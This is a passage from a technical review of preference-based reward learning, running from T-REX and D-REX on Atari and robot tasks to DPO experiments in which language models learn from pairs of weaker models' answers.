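The researchers next trained a reward model to score each moment of play from the picture on the screen. Because 12 demonstrations are very few for training a neural network, they split these into thousands of short clips and ranked each clip according to the demonstration it came from. Some of these rankings are wrong, since bad players have good moments. A clip's score is the sum of its moments' scores, and training with the Bradley-Terry loss pushes up the scores of clips from higher-ranked demonstrations. The researchers also hid the on-screen game score and the number of lives so that the reward model could not base its scores on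 them.

In most of the games, the clip from the better demonstration started no earlier than the other clip. This encourages the reward model to give higher rewards for progress through the game, so the method uses some information beyond the ranking.

Finally, the student learns to play by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores in place of the real ones.

### Passing the best demonstration

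T-REX's demonstrations were poor ones from a program saved at intervals early in its training, while it was still learning to play. T-REX's student still beat the best demonstration in 7 of 8 games, and in four it more than doubled the best demonstration's score. A student that imitated the same demonstrations scored below their average in every game. An earlier method's student beat the best demonstration in only 3 of 9 games, even though its demonstrations were 38 times better on average and it also used 3,400 comparisons collected during training.

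The table gives the scores, first with correct rankings and then with rankings from paid online workers:

| Game | Best demonstration | Student, correct rankings | Accuracy of workers' rankings | Student, workers' rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
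| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers trained three students per game and reported the one with the best real score, which a user without access to the score could not do. The huge gain in Q*bert also came largely from repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that no demonstration contained.

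Three simulated robots had to move forward as far as possible. Their results are averages over five training runs. A one-legged hopper learned from nine demonstrations, the best of which covered 3.7 units of distance. It reached 15.1, close to the 15.9 it reached when trained on the true reward. A two-legged "cheetah" reached 46.9 after learning from demonstrations that covered at most 12.5, but training on the true reward took it to 199. A four-legged "ant" reached only 7.3 when it learned from better demonstrations, the best of which covered 54.6.

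To see why some students failed, Brown and colleagues took recordings of play much better than any demonstration and compared the reward model's scores with the real ones. In five of the eight games, predicted reward kept rising with true reward well beyond the demonstrated range. In Space Invaders, the screen the reward model scored highest showed every alien destroyed, which had not happened in any demonstration. The match was weaker for the ant, in Hero, and in Pong, where the reward model gave higher scores to long games without a clear winner.

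In Hero, the player has to find a way through a maze while pursuing several goals. The method failed on similar games when the demonstrations came from human novices. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, though it beat the best novice in three of the five games. *SPLASH!* points out that people also find it hard to rank recordings that show different parts of a long task.

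### When the ranking is wrong

In the main experiments, the rankings came from the real scores, so the judge was perfect and the student could not surpass it. The results do show that a student can outperform the samples it learned from.

The online workers, who were more realistic judges, watched two demonstrations side by side and picked the better one. The researchers took the majority of six verdicts on each pair and dropped pairs with no clear winner. The student still outscored the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Beam Rider it won by a wide margin even though more than a third of the labels were wrong. In Enduro, where the labels were slightly less accurate, it scored almost nothing.

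The workers did not play the games, and the researchers did not ask them to compare the student's play with the demonstrations. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the student became a better player than its judges or whether it improved in ways they could not see, though most people could probably tell a Breakout game of 253 points from one of 32.

Brown and colleagues also added errors by swapping adjacent demonstrations in the hopper's ranking. Performance held up reasonably well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. In another test they replaced the judge with the assumption that the demonstrating program's later attempts were better than its earlier ones. Like "the larger model's answer wins", this rule needs no one to look at the performances. The hopper and the cheetah still outperformed their best demonstrations at every level of demonstration quality.

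### Making a ranking by adding noise

A follow-up method, D-REX, removes the need for ranked demonstrations. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) first trained a program to imitate the demonstrator, then made it worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones. In the video games, they replaced 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the actions, and the program played 20 times at each setting. They ranked performances with fewer random actions above those with more, and otherwise followed T-REX.

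The imitating program played about as well as the demonstrator did on average, so the pairs contained almost no play better than the original demonstrations. All the information about how to improve came from comparisons with play the researchers had made worse. Even so, the student did better than the best demonstration in 8 of 9 tasks, again counting the best of three training runs. In Breakout it scored 94.7, against 59 for the best demonstration.

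Noisy players die sooner, so the reward model might learn only that long games are good. The researchers checked this by training other students with one point for every moment they survived. D-REX did better than these students in every video game except Pong. The method still depends on random actions making performance steadily worse, and *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) cautions that this may not hold in more complex tasks.

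### What a ranking adds

Brown, Goo and Niekum also prove a condition under which a student is certain to pass its demonstrators' average:

best possible total − demonstrators' average total > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward at any single moment, and d measures how far the student's behaviour is from the best possible behaviour. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the best possible total is 100, the demonstrators average 90, γ is 0.99 and e is 0.01. The error term is then 2, so the student passes the demonstrators if d is below 8. The student can therefore pass them even when the learned reward is slightly wrong, and the allowable error grows as the demonstrators get worse.

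The weakness is that e covers every situation the student could meet, including those that appear in no demonstration, where the error cannot be measured from the data.

Demonstrations without a ranking leave the reward even less certain. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits every set of demonstrations. A single strict ranking of two demonstrations rules out this reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison excludes some of the possible weights. In an idealised case where comparisons split the possible weights at random, each one removes half of those that remain, so seven exclude 99%.

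The difference can be large. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) tested a method called Bayesian REX, which keeps many possible rewards and gives more weight to those that fit the ranking better. The test used 100 six-by-six grid worlds, with random walks as demonstrations. With 30 ranked walks, the student's total reward fell short of the best possible by 0.006 on average, compared with 3.158 for an older Bayesian method that ignored the ranking.

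That comparison favors the newer method, because the older one assumes competent demonstrators. Given 30 perfect demonstrations, the older method also reached 0.006. A version given random walks labeled as good or bad did better than the unlabeled version, but with 20 walks it still fell short by at least 0.843. In a world this simple, correctly ranked random walks were as useful as the same number of perfect demonstrations.

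But correct comparisons can still lead to the wrong reward if they leave out an important pair. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three actions, the first of which is best. One demonstration always takes the first action, two almost always take the second, and one always takes the third. The data compare the first three demonstrations only with the last, which correctly loses every time. The rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and the best fit gives everything to the second action because it accounts for two of the three wins. Adding comparisons between the first demonstration and the middle two would move the whole reward to the first action.

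### Rewards that follow the wrong feature

A reward model can also learn something that merely accompanies success. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 correctly labelled pairs for each of several simulated robot tasks. The performances ranged from expert to completely random, so the data included good behaviour. The researchers then compared students trained on the learned reward with students trained on the true one:

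| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the student folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. Good performances in the data were slightly faster, so the reward model gave a little credit for speed, and spinning was far faster than anything in the training data. The feeding robot learned to move the spoon towards the patient's mouth and then on past the head. In almost every recording, the spoon approached from the front, where moving further forward was always an improvement.

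The learned reward scored these failures higher than the behaviour of students trained on the true reward, so better reinforcement learning would not have fixed them. High accuracy on new pairs did not reveal the problem, because those pairs came from the same kinds of performance as the training data. The D-REX condition fails here for the same reason, since the reward is accurate on behaviour covered by the data but the student learns behaviour outside it.

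When a simulated judge mislabelled just under 3% of pairs, collecting more comparisons seemed to lower the student's performance. Label errors did much less harm in the hopper experiment, and differences between the tasks may explain why. Tien and colleagues found that, given enough data, learned rewards were roughly right for the cheetah, which they attribute to its true reward depending almost entirely on forward speed. T-REX's robot results came from similarly simple tasks. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the usual safeguard of penalising the student for leaving the training data made performance worse.

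More varied data can help, and so can adding reasons to the comparisons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained a reward model on images in which a robot should pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red. The model chose correctly in 83% of new pairs with the same colours, but in only 17% once the researchers swapped the colours. Training one model on four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, raised this to 53%. Adding the reason "the cube is larger" to each comparison raised it to 96%. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes how reward models for language can pick up on length or style in the same way.

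Bayesian REX produces many candidate rewards, whose predictions may differ on unfamiliar behaviour, and this could serve as a warning sign. In Beam Rider, a player that did nothing survived until the game timed out and scored zero. Its average predicted reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four ordinary players. But the fifth percentile across the candidate rewards, a more cautious estimate, was −1,557 for the idle player and 31.5 for the ordinary one.

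A cautious estimate can also undervalue real improvement. In Breakout, the student trained by Bayesian REX scored 401 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. Yet its cautious estimate was −370, lower than that of a player who never released the ball. The candidate rewards varied in how they valued the student's play because it had gone so far beyond the data. Brown, Coleman and colleagues then added one recording of each player to the ranking, with the student at the top and the idle player at the bottom. The student's cautious estimate rose to 289, and the idle player's fell to −13.5.

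## Training a stronger model on pairs of weaker answers

The students in the T-REX experiments started out unable to play, so they could learn even from poor performances. A language model has usually learned from a vast amount of text and imitated many good answers before preference training begins, so it is less obvious that it can learn from answers worse than its own.

### Pairs with no right answer

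In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) asked what a model could learn if every answer in its training pairs was wrong. They used four tasks in which one wrong answer can be closer to the truth than another. One task was to find the shortest route through a network. If the shortest route has length 5, a route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. The other tasks were filling three blanks in a knowledge puzzle, writing biographies and answering common-sense questions.

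Three models, Llama3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, each wrote ten answers to every question. The researchers threw away the correct ones and tried several ways of deciding which of two wrong answers was less wrong, most of them with a language model as judge. On average, the methods labeled 55.3% of pairs correctly. The best method had GPT-4o score every answer and kept only the 10% of pairs with the widest difference in score, and it was right 70.9% of the time.

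Yao and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs at a time. Its accuracy rose by 4.5 points on average across the tasks and labelling methods. The best combination used GPT-4o's widest-gap pairs, with answers from all three models, and raised accuracy by 7.0 points. More than half of that gain came from the network task, where the share of correct routes rose from 14.2% to 30.3%. When Llama3-8B wrote all the wrong answers, the same labelling method still raised its accuracy by 6.0 points.

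More accurate labels did not reliably help more. When the researchers used the answer key to label every pair correctly, accuracy rose by only 4 to 5 points, probably because GPT-4o's filter had kept the pairs whose answers differed most, while the perfectly labelled set included many pairs whose answers were close.

The student did better than the answers it was trained on, since none of them was correct. But the test sets had only about 60 questions or fewer per task, and accuracy hardly changed on two related tasks that were not in the training data. On the three tasks where the researchers also tried pairs with one right answer, those pairs raised accuracy by up to 13.4 points on average, compared with 6.4 for the best set of wrong-only pairs. The best judge, GPT-4o, was also far stronger than the student, so the experiment could not show a student surpassing its judge.

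### Copying a change instead of an answer

In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) transferred the effect of preference training from a small model to a larger one. They trained the small model, Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of AI-graded answers. They could then calculate how much the training had raised or lowered the model's probability of writing any given answer.

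The larger model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, learned to change its own probabilities in the same proportions. For each answer in the training data, the method minimises

[γ × ln(large model's new probability / its old probability) − ln(small model's probability after DPO / before DPO)]² / answer length

where γ is a setting that the researchers choose. If training succeeds completely,

large model's new probability ∝ its old probability × (small model after / small model before)^(1/γ)

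This is the same formula as for DPO's ideal student, except that the small model after training replaces the source of chosen answers, and the small model before training replaces the source of rejected ones. The larger model needs only one answer per prompt, not a pair, and the method works even on the answers that UltraFeedback's grader rejected.

The researchers tested the models on Arena-Hard, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. DPO raised the small model's win rate from 2.4% to 4.0%. Transferring that change to the large model raised its win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%, while training the large model directly with DPO on the same data resulted in a win rate of 39.3%. DPO did not raise the score of an even smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, but transferring that model's change raised the large model's win rate to 45.0%.

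Zhu and colleagues write that they cannot explain why the effect grows in the larger model. The formula allows for this growth. In a dialogue experiment they set γ to 0.1, which raises the small model's ratio to the tenth power. But the formula does not explain why the change was still an improvement when the larger model amplified it so much.

The improvement was also narrow. The large model's average on five tests of knowledge, truthfulness and maths rose from 65.5 to 66.6, and the whole rise came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The transferred change made the model's answers score much better with an AI judge, but its score on GSM8K, a maths test, stayed at 77.9.

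### Three small experiments

Geng and colleagues cite both papers as preliminary evidence for their own hypothesis about weak pairs. They first ran a pilot study on UltraFeedback, removing all answers from models rated close to or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots in pairs. For each prompt, they paired the remaining answer that GPT-4 had scored highest with a lower-scoring one.

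Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight standard tests before training. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 64.5, while imitating the chosen answers lowered it to 56.1. The 3B version went from 57.8 to 59.0 with DPO and to 54.0 with imitation. The 8B model's gap of more than eight points between DPO and imitation is unlikely to be due to chance, but its 0.6-point gain from DPO is less certain. More than half of that gain came from IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as "exactly 3 paragraphs", and two of the eight scores fell.

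Next, Geng and colleagues wanted a quality they could count exactly, and chose the number of bold headings in an answer. They asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to include bold sections, without saying how many, and it averaged 5.9. They then trained it on answers with fixed numbers of headings:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 | 4.4 |
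| Imitate answers with 9 | 24.6 |
| Prefer 3 to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 to another with 3 | 6.1 |

The last two rows are the controls. Reversing the labels reversed the effect, and pairs with no difference in headings left the model almost where it started, so the order of the answers must have caused the increase. Imitating answers with three headings pulled the model down towards three, as expected. (Imitating nine overshot badly, so imitation doesn't always stop at its examples either.)

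The student's answers had 27 times as many headings as its training samples, which counted as success on the researchers' chosen measure, but they were much worse by any ordinary standard. In one reply to a question about graph theory, the student made nearly every word a separate heading. The pairs established only that three headings were better than two, and nobody had compared six with eighty. The student extrapolated from the pairs without improving its answers. If a score measures only the trait that the pairs reward, a rise in that score doesn't show whether the answers have improved.

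The third experiment tested general quality. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B Instruct each answered the same 50,000 prompts. The 8B model was then trained to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's. Both models always wrote their most probable next word, so the preferred answers were exactly what the 8B model would have written without this training.

The student's average rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and seven of the eight scores went up. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. Geng and colleagues chose the training settings using only one of the eight tests, GSM8K. The 0.4-point gain is very small, and on GSM8K the difference is about seven problems out of 1,319. The consistent direction across tests and the 1.1-point gap between correct and reversed labels are better evidence than the size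 of the gain.

### Replacing the strong models

These experiments showed that weak pairs could help a little. To test whether they could replace the data developers use, Geng and colleagues used the recipe from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). It starts from Llama 3.1 8B, a base model that Meta had trained only to predict text. The first stage trains the model to imitate good answers, producing Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the student in the GSM8K example. The next stage is DPO.

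For the DPO stage, the Tülu team had collected answers from 22 models, including some with over 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o grade them. The grading alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the student model but replaced the answer pairs. They paired each answer from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct and always labeled the larger model's answer as chosen. Producing the chosen answers took about 6% of the original computation. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o gave these answers an average of 3.98, compared with 4.44 for the chosen answers in the Tülu data.

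The student's average score on eleven tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 when it trained on the original Tülu data. Two other weak data sets raised the average less, to 61.1 with pairs from Llama 3.2 3B and 1B and to 59.3 with pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B.

A lead of 0.4 points means little here, because Geng and colleagues tuned the settings for each data set, ran the best configuration with five random seeds and reported the best run, as the Tülu team had also done. The important result is that the two kinds of data performed about equally well. The recipe also worked on another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the preference data its developers had built. The gains were smaller in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), where single source pairs raised two smaller students' averages by 0.2 to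 1.6 points.

Geng and colleagues read through pairs from their best data set and found no single pattern in how the answers differed. In one pair, the problem is to work out how many of 30 cupcakes are left after 24 pupils, a teacher and an assistant each get one. The 3B model correctly calculates that 4 are left, while the 1.5B model leaves out the two adults and gets 6. In other pairs, the 3B model gives more detail, or explains its reasoning where the 1.5B model gives only the answer. The chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), so the student was not simply learning to write longer answers.

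### How big a gap, and how good an answer

To go beyond the 3B and 1.5B models, Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each pairing gave one data set, with the larger model's answers as the chosen ones. GPT-4o graded 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between two models' average grades as the quality gap.

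Wider gaps produced better students up to about 0.55 points, where the results levelled off. The original Tülu data followed the same curve. Both it and the 3B-over-1.5B data have gaps above 0.55, which would explain why they did equally well. The theorem about logistic regression also links a wider gap to a larger improvement, but it does not predict a plateau.

The gap may not be the whole explanation. Within one family of models, a wide gap usually means that a very small model wrote the rejected answers, and very small models have crude faults. Geng and colleagues suspect that their very small models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, which would explain why the 0.5B model's answers averaged 1,318 tokens. Learning to avoid such failures is different from learning to reason better, but a single quality score doesn't distinguish between the two.

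Training on two data sets made the student worse than it was before. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The student became less likely to write either answer in these pairs. The researchers suggest that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. If they are right, a developer with access to excellent models could get a worse student by pairing answers from two of them than by pairing answers from two small models.

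Better sources of chosen answers helped until the source was about as good as the student, and added little after that. Answers from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the student, gave smaller gains than their quality gap would predict. Geng and colleagues compared the best result for each chosen source, which favours the larger models because the 72B model had six possible partners and the 1.5B model only one. The gains levelled off despite this advantage, so the levelling-off is probably real.

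Pan and colleagues found a larger benefit from raising the quality of the chosen answers, but this may be partly due to the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers, because their poorest chosen answers were only slightly better than the rejected ones.

Imitation, by contrast, helped only when the source was stronger than the student, and stronger sources helped more. Even so, training the student to imitate the 72B model's answers improved it less than training it to prefer the 3B model's answers to a smaller model's. This comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, because the student had already been trained to imitate answers from people and from GPT-4o and may have had little left to gain that way.

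### Does it matter who labels the pairs?

The rule that the larger model's answer is better must sometimes be wrong. To find out how often, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the pairs from their best data set, and it agreed with the rule on 80.5% of them. For comparison, they cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human judges about 65% of the time.

The researchers then trained the student again on GPT-4o's labels. Its average score was 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 it reached with the rule. Training on GPT-4o's labels led to a higher score on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7), but lower scores on MATH, a set of competition maths problems (40.6 against 42.6), and on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length. The researchers think that GPT-4o favoured longer answers and that the student learned to write them, since its answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts were about 200 characters longer.

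A judge that reads the answers therefore brought no clear benefit over the rule, which ignores their content. But the rule depends on knowing that the 3B model is generally better than the 1.5B one, which people learned by testing both on problems with known answers. A developer who didn't know which of two sources was better would need a judge again.

The rule can also favour the worse model for a whole category of behaviour. Geng and colleagues ran six safety tests, on which the student's average score fell from 93.2 before training to 85.5 afterwards. The student still refused openly dangerous requests, but its score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 2.5 3B, whose answers the rule preferred, is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, scoring 57.6 against 71.1. The researchers suggest that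 the student became easier to jailbreak by learning from this preference.

That explanation can't be complete, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model, yet training on pairs from those two also lowered the student's resistance, to 82.0. Training on the original Tülu data lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suspect the cause is the prompts, which all these data sets share. If few of the prompts produce answers that differ in safety, the pairs can't teach the student to preserve its resistance.

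### The headline result, test by test

An average over eleven tests can hide where a source is stronger than the student. The table sets the student's scores beside those of Qwen 2.5 3B, the model that wrote the chosen answers in the best weak data set:

| Test | Chosen source | Student before | Student after weak pairs | Student after Tülu data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 69.5 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
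| PopQA (factual recall) | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (AI judge's preference) | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| IFEval (obeying instructions) | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 57.6 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
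| TruthfulQA (avoiding falsehoods) | 57.2 | 46.8 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 90.5 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| HumanEval+ (coding, stricter checks) | 87.4 | 79.8 | 81.7 | 80.8 |
| Average | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

The source and the student have nearly the same average, but the source is far worse at recalling facts and reading passages, and twice as good at competition maths. It beats the untrained student on seven of the eleven tests. Calling its answers "weak data" is fair on average but wrong for maths.

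About two thirds of the student's total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, MATH and TruthfulQA, where the source model was ahead of the student. On MATH, the student gained 11.4 points and still finished more than 20 points behind the source. The gains on these three benchmarks show only that a student can learn from a better model, which was not in dispute.

More than a third of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which also accounts for the weak data's entire lead over the Tülu data. On the other ten tests, both student models average 66.1.

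GSM8K is stronger evidence for the hypothesis. The source started ahead of the student, 77.7 to 76.0, and the trained student passed it with 83.4. IFEval is stronger still, because the source started 7.3 points behind the student and the student still improved by 7.3 points. On the other three tests where the source was behind, the student gained 2.1 points on PopQA, 0.8 on DROP and 0.2 on BigBenchHard.

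The clearest evidence comes from the Qwen pairs, which produced the smallest overall gain. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores below the student on nine of the eleven tests, equals it on one and beats it only on MATH. After learning to prefer this model's answers to the 0.5B model's, the student scored higher on eight of those nine tests, with an average gain of 1.7 points across all nine. Its GSM8K score rose from 76.0 to 79.8, although the 1.5B model solves only 66.2% of the problems. The Llama pairs give less clear evidence because Llama 3.2 3B scores below the student on only seven tests. The student improved on five of those, with an average gain of 1.3 points across all seven.

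A student can therefore outscore both of its sources on ordinary tests of ability, by several points in grade-school maths. On tests where the source really is weaker, the typical gain seems to be one or two points, well below the headline figure of 6.2. Geng and colleagues ran a control with reversed labels in the experiments on headings and on the student's own answers, but they report no such control for the Tülu test.

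### New ability, or ability the student already had

The MATH scores suggest that the gains depended little on how good the sources were at maths. The three chosen sources, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 3B, score 39.6, 41.6 and 63.1. The students trained on their pairs scored 40.9, 39.9 and 42.6, respectively. The best source was more than 20 points ahead of the other two, but its student was less than three points ahead of theirs. Training on the original Tülu data, which has answers from much larger models, also led to a score of 42.6.

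Meta's own chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, comes from the same base model as the student but was trained entirely separately. In Geng and colleagues' tests, it scores 43.0 on MATH and 83.7 on GSM8K, while the student trained on the best weak pairs scores 42.6 and 83.4. The similar scores suggest that the base model largely determined how well the student could perform, and that several kinds of preference data were enough to reach that level.

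The student had also learned earlier to imitate examples that included about 220,000 maths problems with solutions written by GPT-4o, according to Lambert and colleagues. It may have picked up useful methods from these solutions without applying those methods reliably. Pairs that set a careful answer against a rushed one could then have taught it to apply them more consistently.

Some of the gain may not come from better maths, since a student model that learns to finish its answers properly will score higher on a test even if its reasoning hasn't changed. Lambert and colleagues note that many of the lowest scores in their model comparisons come from repetition or answers in the wrong format. For example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 14.1 on DROP while the smaller 0.5B model scores 25.3, which looks more like a formatting problem than worse reading.

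However, training on the pairs left room for improvement. In the original Tülu recipe, DPO raised the student's GSM8K score from 76.2 to 84.3. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the student only for answers that a program could confirm were correct, raised it to 87.6. That stage raised the MATH score only from 42.0 to 43.7.

A more direct test would give the untrained student many attempts at each problem. If it sometimes solves the problems that the trained student solves on the first try, training has made an existing ability more reliable. If it never does, training has probably added a new one. MATH and GSM8K scores are based on one attempt per problem, so they cannot distinguish between these cases.

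The Tülu evaluation's two coding tests, HumanEval and HumanEval+, count a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works. The student averaged about 83 on them both before and after training on the best weak pairs, and also about 83 after training on the original Tülu data. The pairs therefore did not noticeably widen the range of coding problems the student could solve. They may have made it more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, which these tests do not measure.

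Coding is only one skill, and the student was already good at it. *Olmo 3* (2025) used the same kind of pairs on a model trained to reason at length. The model then solved more problems than before from AIME, a hard school maths competition, even when both versions had several attempts.

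## Later tests: reasoning tasks, several source pairs, and a failure to match judged data

One weakness of the main result from Geng and colleagues is that, in their best data set, the model that wrote the chosen answers was twice as good at competition maths as the student. In 2026 two groups used source pairs clearly weaker than the student, and the student still improved. A third group found that training on answers from a single source pair worked far worse than training on varied answers ranked by a judge.

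### Weak pairs for a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained one such model, Nvidia's Nemotron-8B, on pairs of solutions to 16,500 maths problems. In one data set, the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 wrote both solutions, and an automatic check confirmed that the chosen one was right and the rejected one wrong. In the other, s1-7B wrote the chosen solutions and s1-3B, a smaller model from the same family, wrote the rejected ones, and neither was checked.

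DPO on the two data sets improved the student by similar amounts. Imitating DeepSeek-R1's chosen solutions also improved the student, but imitating s1-7B's made it worse.

These sources were weaker on average than the student was before training. Across the study's seven maths tests, the untrained student averaged 71.1, compared with 51.4 for s1-7B and 34.7 for s1-3B. The student scored lower than s1-7B only on GSM8K.

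Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the rejected source and used better and better models for the chosen solutions, up to Nemotron-49B. The student's maths scores hardly changed, but its science and coding scores rose, which the researchers attribute to the wider quality gap. However, because the rejected source was fixed, the gap widened only when the chosen source improved, so the student may simply have learned from a stronger model. Nemotron-49B scores 77.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against the student's 57.7.

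### When the wrong answer wins

To test how much the correctness of the final answer matters, Lee and colleagues built four sets of pairs from one model's solutions (Nemotron-4B's) to the same 3,500 problems: right preferred to wrong, right to right, wrong to wrong, and wrong to right. All four sets raised the student's maths average from about 71.1. Preferring right to wrong raised it most, to 73.0, and preferring wrong to wrong raised it least, to 71.9. Preferring wrong to right gave a score between these two.

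Swapping the labels therefore removed at most 1.1 of the 1.9 points gained. In Geng and colleagues' 2025 control, the swap taught an 8B model to prefer a smaller model's answers to its own, and the 8B model then performed worse than it had before training.

The difference between correct and swapped labels in that experiment is also 1.1 points. The tests are different, so the match is partly luck, but the two studies' findings about the label may be closer than they seem. Lee and colleagues' experiment differs in that something raised all four students' scores, whatever the label.

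Part of the gain may come from keeping the best-performing saved copy from each training run, which tends to make every run look better than it is. The formula for DPO's ideal student also predicts no change when both answers come from the same source and their order is arbitrary. If the order of two right solutions was arbitrary, the gain from right-over-right pairs needs an explanation other than preference. A fifth set with random labels would have measured this gain directly.

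Reversing the pairs was also a milder change than in Geng and colleagues' test, where it reversed every difference between two models. In Lee and colleagues' pairs, it changed only which final answer was preferred, and a solution with a wrong answer can be well reasoned up to one slip. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, which would explain why the label mattered so little. That conclusion doesn't explain why preferring wrong solutions to right ones helped, since wrong solutions presumably contain worse reasoning on average.

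### Choosing pairs by the quality of their reasoning

Lee and colleagues next had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rate solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- factuality: the solution uses the numbers and conditions given in the problem
- strategy coherence: the overall plan suits the problem
- step coherence: each step follows from the one before
- computational precision: the arithmetic and algebra are free of errors
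- signal-to-noise: the solution contains little repetition or digression

From the 16,500 pairs that favoured s1-32B's outputs over s1-3B's, they kept only the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 with the widest gap in one of these qualities. Training on 1,000 pairs raised the student's scores by up to 2.0 points on easier maths and 2.3 on harder maths. With 5,000, its score on harder maths came within 0.65 points of the 60% it reached with all 16,500. Selecting by step coherence worked most consistently.

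The experiment provides little evidence about which quality matters, because 87% of the top 1,000 pairs for step coherence were also in the top 1,000 for strategy coherence. The researchers also didn't train on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, which might have worked as well. And selecting pairs this way requires a large judge to read every answer, which the size rule was meant to avoid.

### Combining several source pairs

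The theorem about logistic regression suggests that training on many source pairs should work better than training on one if their errors are unrelated. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, tested this with Qwen3-8B as the student. For reasoning, they used three source pairs, which answered 7,473 GSM8K questions. For search tasks, in which a model looks up facts in Wikipedia and combines them, they used four pairs and 8,000 questions.

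They trained a separate update to the student on each pair using LoRA, which keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a small correction to each weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. For one of Qwen3-8B's larger matrices, the correction has about 2% as many numbers as the matrix itself. They then merged the separate updates into one.

The simplest way to merge corrections is to average them. Sun and colleagues instead break each correction into a set of directions and strengths. Different training runs can represent similar changes with differently rotated directions, so they rotate each set to line up with the first as closely as possible, then average the directions and strengths separately.

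| Training | Reasoning (4 tests) | Search (7 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Weakest single pair | 73.3 | 50.9 |
| Best single pair | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| All pairs mixed in one data set | 74.9 | 52.8 |
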